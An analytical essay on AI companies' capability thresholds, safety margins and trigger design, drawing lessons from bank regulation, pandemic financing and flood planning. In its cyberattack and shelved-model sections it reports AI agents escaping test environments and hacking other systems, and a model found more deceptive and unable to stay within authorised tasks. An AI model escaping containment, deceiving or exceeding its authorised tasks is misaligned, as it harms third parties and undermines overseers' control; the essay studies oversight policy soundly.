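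- People rely heavily on an AI system and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

Anthropic crosses the research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal pace. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

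Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also analyses a new model separately on release if the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors. For a model it uses internally, it does this within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. These separate analyses matter because an ability that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in the six months that can separate two Risk Reports.

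The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, have AI search them for threats, and run ambitious security projects. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, which is that a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

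Anthropic promises to delay a model if the company is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, though the company says it would still consider pausing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

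OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI had previously said that it would release no model posing more than a medium risk. Under this version, it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new version has a more sensible structure but commits OpenAI to little, because it does not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

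Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. As Karnofsky describes the 2024 version, the company would pause deployment or development, or add protections such as more precise early-warning tests, if a model reached the warning threshold on a test before its safeguards were ready. The company did not specify in advance which safeguards each level required.

Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework added an alert threshold, a test result meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The framework does not give a number for this safety margin. Setting it requires a forecast of how far a model will improve between tests, which is difficult when the tests have no fixed schedule.

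| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, escape from human control |
| How often | Reports every 3 to 6 months, plus major new models | Before releasing a major new model | No fixed interval |
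| Early warning | No figure | No figure | Alert threshold, no figure |
| Forecast needed | Yes, for automated research | For planning | Yes, to set the alert threshold |
| Response | Safeguards and reports, with delay in two stated situations | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Hold the model back or add protections |
| Who can let a model proceed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leadership | Internal governance bodies |

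### How Anthropic's buffer disappeared

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all at first tied their tests to effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic called for tests after a fourfold increase or after three months of improvements made since a model's main training. Its tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe with six times the effective compute.

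If a model fell just short of the trigger at one test, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, which would leave a further 1.5-fold increase within the buffer for building safeguards. The table converts the buffer into months, using the growth rates from the policy's example and assuming that Anthropic tests at a fourfold increase or at the stated interval, whichever comes first.

| Growth in effective compute | A sixfold buffer lasts | Time left for safeguards with 3-month tests | With 6-month tests |
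|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a year | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81 times a year | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |

Quarterly tests would leave more than six months to build a safeguard at the normal rate, but less than two months at double that rate. The buffer also depends on effective compute reliably predicting dangerous abilities, which may increase sharply when compute rises only a little.

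In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also removed the buffer from the policy, explaining in its changelog that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large a buffer needed to be. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, using informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

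Anthropic had already struggled to follow the original rule. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's answers, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the team had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and relied on rough predictions instead. The company judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that it might need numerical predictions in future.

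The objection to the buffer was reasonable, since nobody could show that six was the right number. But without it, staff still had to decide how far from a threshold was far enough, and exponential growth bias can distort an informal estimate of future growth more easily than a written number. Had the buffer of six stayed in place, crude as it was, anyone who wanted a smaller one would have had to explain why.

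Anthropic's later changes went further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced this with the separate company plans and industry recommendations.

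Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had done little, and some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was not currently possible. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

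An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Both can be right, because a promise can influence people even if its author is free to revise it. Anyone planning around such a promise should count revision as one of the ways a trigger can fail.

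Anthropic has also had trouble defining the research threshold. In February, it defined the threshold as a pace that would compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress itself. In July, it addressed the case in which AI tools speed up research just enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace stays the same and there would be good reason to expect the trend to continue without accelerating.

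### Six tripwires

The companies had published thresholds without explaining how they chose them. In December 2024, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out criteria for choosing them and proposed six. "Tripwire" is his word for a capability threshold. The six abilities are:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
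- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, measured for example by votes changed per dollar;
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up.

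Karnofsky argues that a good tripwire describes an ability that could plausibly cause harm and might arrive fairly soon. The potential damage should be very large, with a real chance of exceeding $100 billion or a substantial chance of exceeding $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build. If a fix is quick and cheap, a developer can apply it as soon as the danger seems at all likely and doesn't need an elaborate commitment. This also follows from the margin formula, in which a short lead time needs only a small margin.

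He also excludes harms that society could contain after the first incidents. If criminals began using AI for fraud, banks might improve their detection before losses became enormous. Excluding such a harm requires judging both how fast it would grow and how fast banks could respond. If the fraud doubled faster than banks could update their systems, early incidents would give too little warning.

Karnofsky's most practical proposal is the limit eval, the hardest test of an ability that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers could then design cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. If a model passes the limit eval itself, no practical test could show that it is safe, and he argues that the developer should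 act as though it may well have crossed the tripwire.

A limit eval defines the danger well but is too slow to serve as the trigger. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of this general kind. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. If a trial takes eight months and the ability doubles every four months, the newest models will be about four times as capable as the one in the trial. The trigger has to be one of the faster tests, with a threshold low enough to allow for the time a limit eval takes.

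### Laws and public commitments

Public rules have so far mostly let companies choose their own thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an explicit calculation of timing. Companies that sign it agree to define risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the tiers already reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

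The Code also calls for safety margins that allow for tests that understate what a model can do, improvements after the test, and safeguards that people may get around. The first two correspond to the elicitation gap and to growth during the lead time. Each company decides how large its margin should be. The Code calls for lighter tests at set points during development, which a company may define by time or training compute. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

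Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power that month to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within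 15 days.

SB 53 sets no capability threshold, safety margin or deadline for building safeguards, and does not require a forecast. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law can therefore penalise a company for ignoring its own trigger, but not for setting the trigger too high.

Companies also keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary ones, and a promise in a voluntary policy does not automatically become a legal duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate document.

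The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates for starting checks are fixed regardless of what any model can do, so misjudging the growth curve does not affect them, but faster progress will not bring them forward either.

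In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to go further. He proposes outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has said it will publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Its roadmap treats the speed of research separately from the safeguards on any one model. A speed limit would lengthen the doubling time, so a given margin would last longer.

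### Biological safeguards in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution for models that it could no longer show were below its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company's main evidence of safety had been that models failed the tests it could run quickly, but these models had begun to pass most of them. Passing those tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, but the company could no longer use failure as evidence that they were safe.

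The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started early. It had committed to them in general terms in September 2023, and by October 2024 its teams were building four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls decide who can use a model with fewer restrictions, for example for safety research.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check requests and answers as they happen and block dangerous ones.
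- Slower monitoring looks again at conversations after they take place.
- Staff search for new ways of getting past the protections and try to close them quickly.

At least seven months therefore passed between the start of the work and the activation of the protections. A company that waited until a model passed the tests before hiring anyone would have had to delay the model's release by about seven months or release it without protections. The case is good evidence that a commitment can lead a company to prepare early. The biology experts whose forecasts were five years too late would have seen little reason to prepare in October 2024.

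The safeguards came before any known catastrophe of the kind they are meant to prevent. This timing is little evidence of how much they achieved, because nobody has established that the models could give decisive help. Anthropic also narrowed the standard on 14 May, the same month it took effect, by excluding company insiders with sophisticated skills and insiders controlled by a foreign state from the threats its security had to withstand. It argued that the dangers at this level did not depend much on insiders stealing a model.

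In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had failed to notice at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic raised its earlier assessment of the risk, though still to no higher than "low". The lead time in the margin formula ends when a safeguard works, and a company can wrongly believe that its safeguard is already working.

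### Automated research in November 2026

Anthropic's research threshold is the clearest case of a trigger that depends on a forecast. In February 2026, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think the evidence adequately supported it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August and covered models up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that the company still judged that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident of this than before. Its models had reached the top of its best tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

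Then the position changed within weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with US regulators in order to sell shares:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors or METR concluded |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic had missed such accelerations in the past, and might imminently reach the threshold |
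| 5 November | METR found it plausible that the company had already reached it by 15 July |
| 10 November | Anthropic had reached it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it calculated that figures in the unpublished version of the August report implied a 1.97-fold speedup in progress, against a threshold of 2. Nobody can measure the speed of AI research to within 2%. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not reached the threshold by then.

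If it had, almost four months passed before Anthropic said so. At recent rates, models' time horizon doubles in about that time. The delay would have been longer if the policy had required an observed speed-up. Benchmark results reflect research finished months earlier, so their trend confirms an acceleration only after it has been under way for some time. Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but the company could make the determination without waiting for a released model that did.

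Outsiders can hardly check a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It showed METR a great deal but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

It is also unclear how much the determination requires of Anthropic. Its plans for logging, security and testing apply, and further reports are due. But outside review becomes compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report leaves out important information. It is uncertain whether any current model has crossed it. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5.2 has not, but Zinner points out that the 10 November filing dropped an earlier statement that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The promise to delay applies only when the company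 is clearly ahead or its rivals are safer. The trigger probably fired before any harm, but the strongest responses in the policy depend on further conditions.

### Cyberattacks from April to December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. The institute reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

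The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and no defenders at work, and an error had given the models extra access at the start, so the results do not show that a member of the public could do the same to a well-defended company. Still, the tests show how quickly a result can change. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, never succeeded on the hardest network. A team using that network as a trigger would have seen scores go from zero to close to the maximum within about half a year. Scores can jump like this when every step of an attack has to work.

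The small network would have been a better trigger for safeguards against attacks on hardened targets, because it gave almost eight months' warning, about two doublings at recent rates. But a year-long programme to secure critical computer systems would still have finished too late if it had begun in April.

Each company's framework determined how it had to respond to that warning. A Claude model was the first to pass, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result did not trigger a specified response. Anthropic could still restrict a model for other reasons. OpenAI tracks cyber abilities and rated both Astra models Critical, its highest level. Google DeepMind's approach called for holding a model back or adding protections once the model reached a warning level.

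OpenAI's response to a Critical model has changed a great deal. Under its 2023 framework, as Karnofsky describes it, the company could not develop a model further if the risk was still critical after safeguards. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's finding is not quite comparable to a rating under that framework, because it concerns what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI may have judged that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The safety of the release therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which a test without them cannot show.

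Some harm has occurred before any decision about release. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations. Safeguards required only at release come too late to prevent an accident during testing, as do safeguards triggered by the result of the test that caused the accident.

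### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

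In this case the company acted before the public could use the model, so the decision prevented whatever harm a release would have caused. The extent of that harm is unknown, and the evidence consists of OpenAI's own account and press reports. Holding back a release does not protect against harm from a model the company keeps using internally.

The case differs from the others because the problem was how the model behaved, whereas most capability thresholds concern what a model can do. A tendency to deceive may not grow steadily from one model to the next, so a doubling time may not help predict it. A developer has to test each new model and needs a standard strict enough that a bad result stops the release. Test results are harder to interpret when a model identifies the situation as a likely test, a limitation that Anthropic lists in its Risk Report.

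OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only about a month after the planned date for the model it had shelved. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Because OpenAI had another model nearly ready, this was an easier test of its commitment than a result that would have left it with nothing to sell for half a year.

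## Writing commitments that do not rely on intuition

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all require someone to judge how close a model is to a threshold. A company could replace much of that judgment with rules written in advance. Nobody has run a trial of such rules for AI. The case for them rests on experiments with other kinds of growth and on automatic triggers used in banking, disaster finance and flood defence. Several of those triggers failed.

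### Stating the forecast and checking it

In the earlier safety margin example, the danger level is 100, the tests show half of what the model can do, and the model has just scored 18. Someone who reads only "18 out of 100" may see no urgency. The team could instead report that the ability doubles every 4 months, that the model will reach the danger level in 6 months at that rate, and that the safeguard takes 6 months to build.

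Swiss students underestimated growth much less when they were given a doubling time and asked to answer with a length of time. Teichman and Zamir similarly propose that lenders state the cost of a loan in dollars wherever possible, because an interest rate leaves borrowers with a calculation that many get badly wrong. Both formats spare the reader some or all of the compounding.

However, a safety team can only estimate the doubling time, and a single figure can make that estimate look more precise than it is. The team can report both ends of the range instead. If the doubling time could be anything from 3 to 7 months, the model in the example has between 4.5 and 10.5 months left, so a safeguard that takes 6 months may already be late.

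The team should also write down the forecast behind these figures, including the data, the range of growth rates, and the expected score on the next test. Telling people to calculate may achieve little. Teichman and Zamir cite an experiment in which people told to use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people forbidden to use them. In another, a computer system designed to support forecasting helped somewhat. A template that does the compounding would therefore probably help more than a reminder to think carefully about growth.

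Forecasters also need to check their predictions often. Feedback after every guess makes people very accurate, but Teichman and Zamir report that when people had to predict two numbers before seeing either answer, their errors were about ten times larger, though still small. A company that tests quarterly gets only four results a year, so it should compare every one with its forecast.

The company can also decide in advance what counts as a failed forecast. If its 90% ranges are sound, about one result in 20 should land above the top of the range. Two in a row would happen by chance about one time in 400, if the errors were independent. The company could commit to recalculating its trigger with a faster growth rate after two such results, even if its staff still disagree about the cause.

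A company that wants a late trigger could choose data that show slow growth, for example by starting METR's trend in 2019 instead of 2024. Publishing the method before the results limits this freedom but does not remove it. Even so, outsiders can check a numerical forecast against the next result, which they cannot do with a statement that a threshold is "not close".

### Choosing what to measure

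US bank regulators use an automatic trigger based on a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the fund that insures them. Under a 1991 law, regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and must take harsher action as a bank's capital falls.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this worked during the financial crisis that began in 2007. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), every bank that went through the process and then failed cost the insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, as a share of assets, as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. The comparison leaves out any banks that the process saved, and regulators said it had encouraged some banks to raise capital. But the process failed at one of its main purposes, preventing widespread losses.

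The trigger fired late because capital is one of the last things to deteriorate. Loans go bad first, and by the time the losses reduce capital, the bank may be beyond rescue. GAO found that other measures, such as loan quality and access to cash, helped predict failure one to two years ahead.

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, at an estimated cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund of $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) records that both had strong capital at the end of 2022. Other figures showed warning signs. Between 2019 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets almost tripled and Signature's more than doubled, while those of similar banks typically grew by a third. Both also relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers are quick to withdraw in a crisis.

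Like capital, reported incidents are a late signal for an AI commitment, because they appear after the danger has arrived. Tests of the dangerous ability give earlier warning, and tests of its components, such as the individual steps of a cyberattack, may give warning earlier still.

The comparison with banks is limited because GAO could check its indicators against hundreds of failures, while there has been no series of AI catastrophes to check tests against. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, objected that the factors behind past banking crises might not matter in the next one. That objection is stronger for AI because nobody knows which precursors matter. The best answer is to use several indicators chosen for different reasons and keep incidents as a backup trigger.

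Someone then has to decide how many indicators must fire. The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola outbreak to get money quickly to the poorest countries. Its insurance paid out only if seven conditions all held. The Insurer reported in *World Bank pandemic bonds yet to be triggered as growth rate misses* that, at one point in the COVID-19 pandemic, only the growth rate was still too low. According to Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing*, all seven conditions were met on 17 April 2020, more than three weeks after the UK locked down. The facility then released $195.84 million. The bank's own Independent Evaluation Group judged the funding small and not rapid in *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*.

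The strict conditions protected investors who bought the facility's bonds, since they stood to lose money in a false alarm. Suppose each of four independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If one positive test is enough to activate the trigger, the chance of a false alarm is 19%. If all four must be positive, it is less than one in 100,000, but the response has to wait for the slowest test. As with Austin's staged triggers, any single test could start the cheap measures, and the expensive ones could require more evidence.

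### Preparing before the trigger fires

The World Bank facility had arranged its money years in advance, but countries still had to wait for it. *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020), by Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the bank, reports that they received nothing until mid-May. The World Bank (2020) reports that they had received the full sum by 30 September, five and a half months after the trigger fired. A safeguard that a company has designed but never activated may face a similar delay. Rehearsing the whole process, including approvals, would show how long it takes.

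Planners can badly underestimate lead time even when they have no reason to hurry. The Environment Agency manages a long-term plan to protect London and the Thames estuary from tidal flooding. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan higher defences east of the Thames Barrier, up from 5. The deadline for the new defences is still 2040, so the latest date to start planning has moved from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030, before allowing any time for construction.

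Early preparation can also produce the wrong safeguard. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and protections people were working on in 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. But he pointed out that many threats require the same protections. Strong security for a model's weights, for example, would probably help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. A company can build these shared protections first and wait to build specialised ones, such as a filter for one kind of weapon, until tests show which ones it needs.

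There may also be a financial reason to build early. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) describes flood planning on the Hutt River in New Zealand. The planners could have spread the work over many years, but residents asked them to move people away from the river soon, which was the most drastic option. The money was available then and might not have been later. A safety team has the same reason to build early if its budget depends on how well its company is doing.

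### Acting by default

Before the 1991 law, regulators could choose how to deal with a weak bank, and they preferred to work informally with its managers. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. In about half of the cases, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem.

The 1991 law required regulators to act when a bank's capital fell too low but let them decide how to respond to earlier warning signs. More than 80% of the banks that failed in the later crisis had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days. The FDIC raised problems with Signature Bank's access to cash in 2018 and took enforcement action the day before the bank failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve began an informal action against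 Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not completed it when the bank failed eight months later.

| Indicator | Must regulators act? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, before the 1991 law | No | No improvement in about half of 72 cases |
| Capital, since the 1991 law | Yes | Action often too late to prevent losses |
| Loans, cash and management | No | Problems known for years, with little or late action |
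| Loans, cash and management | Yes | Not yet adopted |

GAO has recommended the combination in the last row since 2011. GAO noted that Congress had taken no action on it by February 2026.

The FDIC has tried limiting examiners' discretion without removing it. Since August 2023, an examiner who finds that a bank has left a serious problem uncorrected for a whole examination cycle must consider enforcement, and must justify in writing any recommendation against it. The rule would have forced examiners to consider acting against Signature Bank as early as 2019, though they could still have decided not to. The FDIC has said it will go further and expect examiners to act.

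An AI company could go further by making the safeguard compulsory from the day a score passes the trigger. A named executive could waive the requirement, but would have to sign a statement of the reasons, and the waiver would expire at the next test. If executives spent two months debating a result, the safeguard would apply, or the model would stay off the market, in the meantime. Without this rule, people would keep using the model without the safeguard until the executives decided to impose it.

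AI executives would be more tempted to sign waivers than bank examiners are, because the executives would be restricting their own business rather than someone else's. Publishing each waiver, or sending it to a regulator, would make it harder to sign waivers routinely.

The Federal Reserve defends discretion because, it argues, specific criteria leave examiners little room to respond to new risks. GAO cites a reply from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that rules can set a minimum and discretion can add to it. An AI trigger can work the same way, requiring a response when a score is high and letting staff act on other concerns when it is low.

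Getting people to carry out the rule is a harder problem. Climate planners have spent more than a decade writing plans that specify which measures to take as conditions change. Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers on such plans and concluded that few had been fully implemented anywhere. They blame planning rules that assume fixed conditions, reluctance to create uncertainty for developers, and pressure for quick profits combined with short political cycles. In one case, officials came to understand the uncertainty better but used it to justify a fixed solution, partly because they did not want to prescribe actions that might be hard to enforce later.

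The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences and water supply, has done better. It has legal backing, long-term funding and an evaluation every six years. An AI company that wants its trigger to work would similarly need to set aside staff and money for the response when it writes the commitment.

### When the promise itself is wrong

An automatic rule carries out its author's forecast even when the forecast is wrong. *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in retirement saving. Exponential growth bias and present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to the present, both lead people to save too little. In a representative survey of Americans, a one-standard-deviation increase in either bias was associated with about 10% less in retirement savings.

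Present bias and exponential growth bias call for opposite remedies. People who know they are prone to present bias benefit from binding themselves, for instance by agreeing now to save more later. But if people who misjudge compounding bind themselves, they lock in their most distorted choices, because they judge growth worst when the goal is far away. Suppose someone ignores compounding and expects straight-line growth at 5% a year. Over 30 years, one dollar grows to $4.32, but this person expects $2.50, which is 42% too low. The error is 8% with 10 years to go and zero with one year to go. Such people therefore do better if they can change their plans as retirement approaches. Goda and colleagues argue this from theory and did not test it.

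An AI company may want to release a model now and deal with safeguards later, and it may also misjudge how fast the model's abilities are growing. A promise made in advance protects the company from the temptation to delay safeguards, but locks in the misjudgment.

As with savings, the misjudgment shrinks as the date approaches. With a doubling time of 4 months, the straight-line planner described earlier underestimates the level of an ability by 55% at 9 months ahead, but by only 12% at 2 months ahead. A saver who notices the shortfall late can still catch up, at least partly, by saving more. But if a company notices its error 2 months before the danger level and its safeguard takes 6 months to build, it can only hold the model back. It therefore has to correct its forecast while there is still time to build the safeguard.

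One way to do this is to revise plans on a fixed schedule. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency monitors the Thames estuary every 5 years and revises its plan every 10. Because the dates are fixed, nobody has to prove that things have become bad enough to justify a review. The first full revision brought forward the deadline for upgrading defences west of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040. The replacement has to be working by 2070, so the earlier decision leaves 30 years for approval and construction instead of 20.

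Revising plans every ten years may be enough when sea levels rise slowly, but an AI capability that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold between yearly reviews and 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. A company could tie its reviews to the doubling time, so that they become more frequent when progress speeds up.

AI companies also face competitors, unlike the Environment Agency, which has no rival that gains by building lower walls. A review gives the companies an opportunity to weaken their promises. Anthropic removed its numerical buffer in one revision and its general promise to pause in another, and OpenAI added a provision for matching a rival's release. The companies gave serious reasons for these changes, so outsiders can hardly tell an honest correction from a concession to competition, and the companies' own staff may not be sure either. Competitive pressure is also greatest when a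 model is close to a threshold, which is when people can judge the remaining growth most accurately.

A company could reduce this risk by having different rules for updating measurements and for relaxing promises. The doubling time, the lead time and the elicitation gap are measurements, so a published formula could update the trigger whenever they change. If the doubling time in the earlier example fell from 7 months to 4, the trigger would drop from about 20 to 10.5 without a meeting. The danger level and the acceptable chance of being late are promises, and they are partly choices about how much risk to impose on other people. The company could require the agreement of someone with no stake in the release before relaxing them.

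A company could apply stricter rules immediately, and looser ones only to models whose training starts after the change. It could then correct a rule that proved too strict, but could not use the correction to release a model that had just crossed the threshold. If a careless rival was about to pull ahead, the company could sign a public waiver for one model and keep the rule in place for the next.

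The strongest argument against such limits is that a company may write a weak rule to begin with if it expects to have trouble loosening a strict one. Karnofsky's warning suggests that some early rules will deserve loosening. But waiting one model generation to fix a mistake is a fairly small penalty, and the waiver covers emergencies. The larger weakness is that a company can rewrite all of a voluntary policy, including the limits on rewriting, unless a law or binding contract prevents it.

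### Giving the judgment to experts and models

Teichman and Zamir want decisions about exponential threats to rely less on politicians' intuitions and more on experts who use data, mathematical models and computer systems. They do not expect many governments to hand over the final decision, and they think it should stay political because experts cannot settle how to trade liberty or economic growth against safety. They favour professional bodies that steer the people in charge.

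Teichman and Zamir give the example of Britain's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008. It advises the government on the long-term target for cutting emissions and on a limit for each five-year period, but elected officials decide. Teichman and Zamir credit it with helping to build agreement on climate policy, and several other countries have copied the arrangement. A similar body for AI could publish an official doubling time and recommend triggers. Companies that profit from a low forecast would then no longer be the ones making it, though governments or companies would still decide how to respond.

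Experts make errors too. Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that small differences between models can produce very different predictions, and that a model may contain its author's biases. They credit a report from Imperial College London with pushing the British government towards a lockdown in March 2020. But the government's advisers had been using too long a doubling time until that month, and most of the AI experts surveyed in recent years have underestimated progress. An expert body would therefore need to publish forecast ranges and check them against results, as a company would.

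Teichman and Zamir also warn against assuming that everything that grows fast is a threat requiring a swift and fierce response, because early data reveal little about where the growth will lead. They recommend close monitoring, so that assessments can improve as data arrive. Many AI test scores have risen quickly without any obvious danger, so a fast doubling time should not fire a trigger by itself. It shows how soon an ability will reach a given level, but somebody still has to explain how that level could lead to serious harm.

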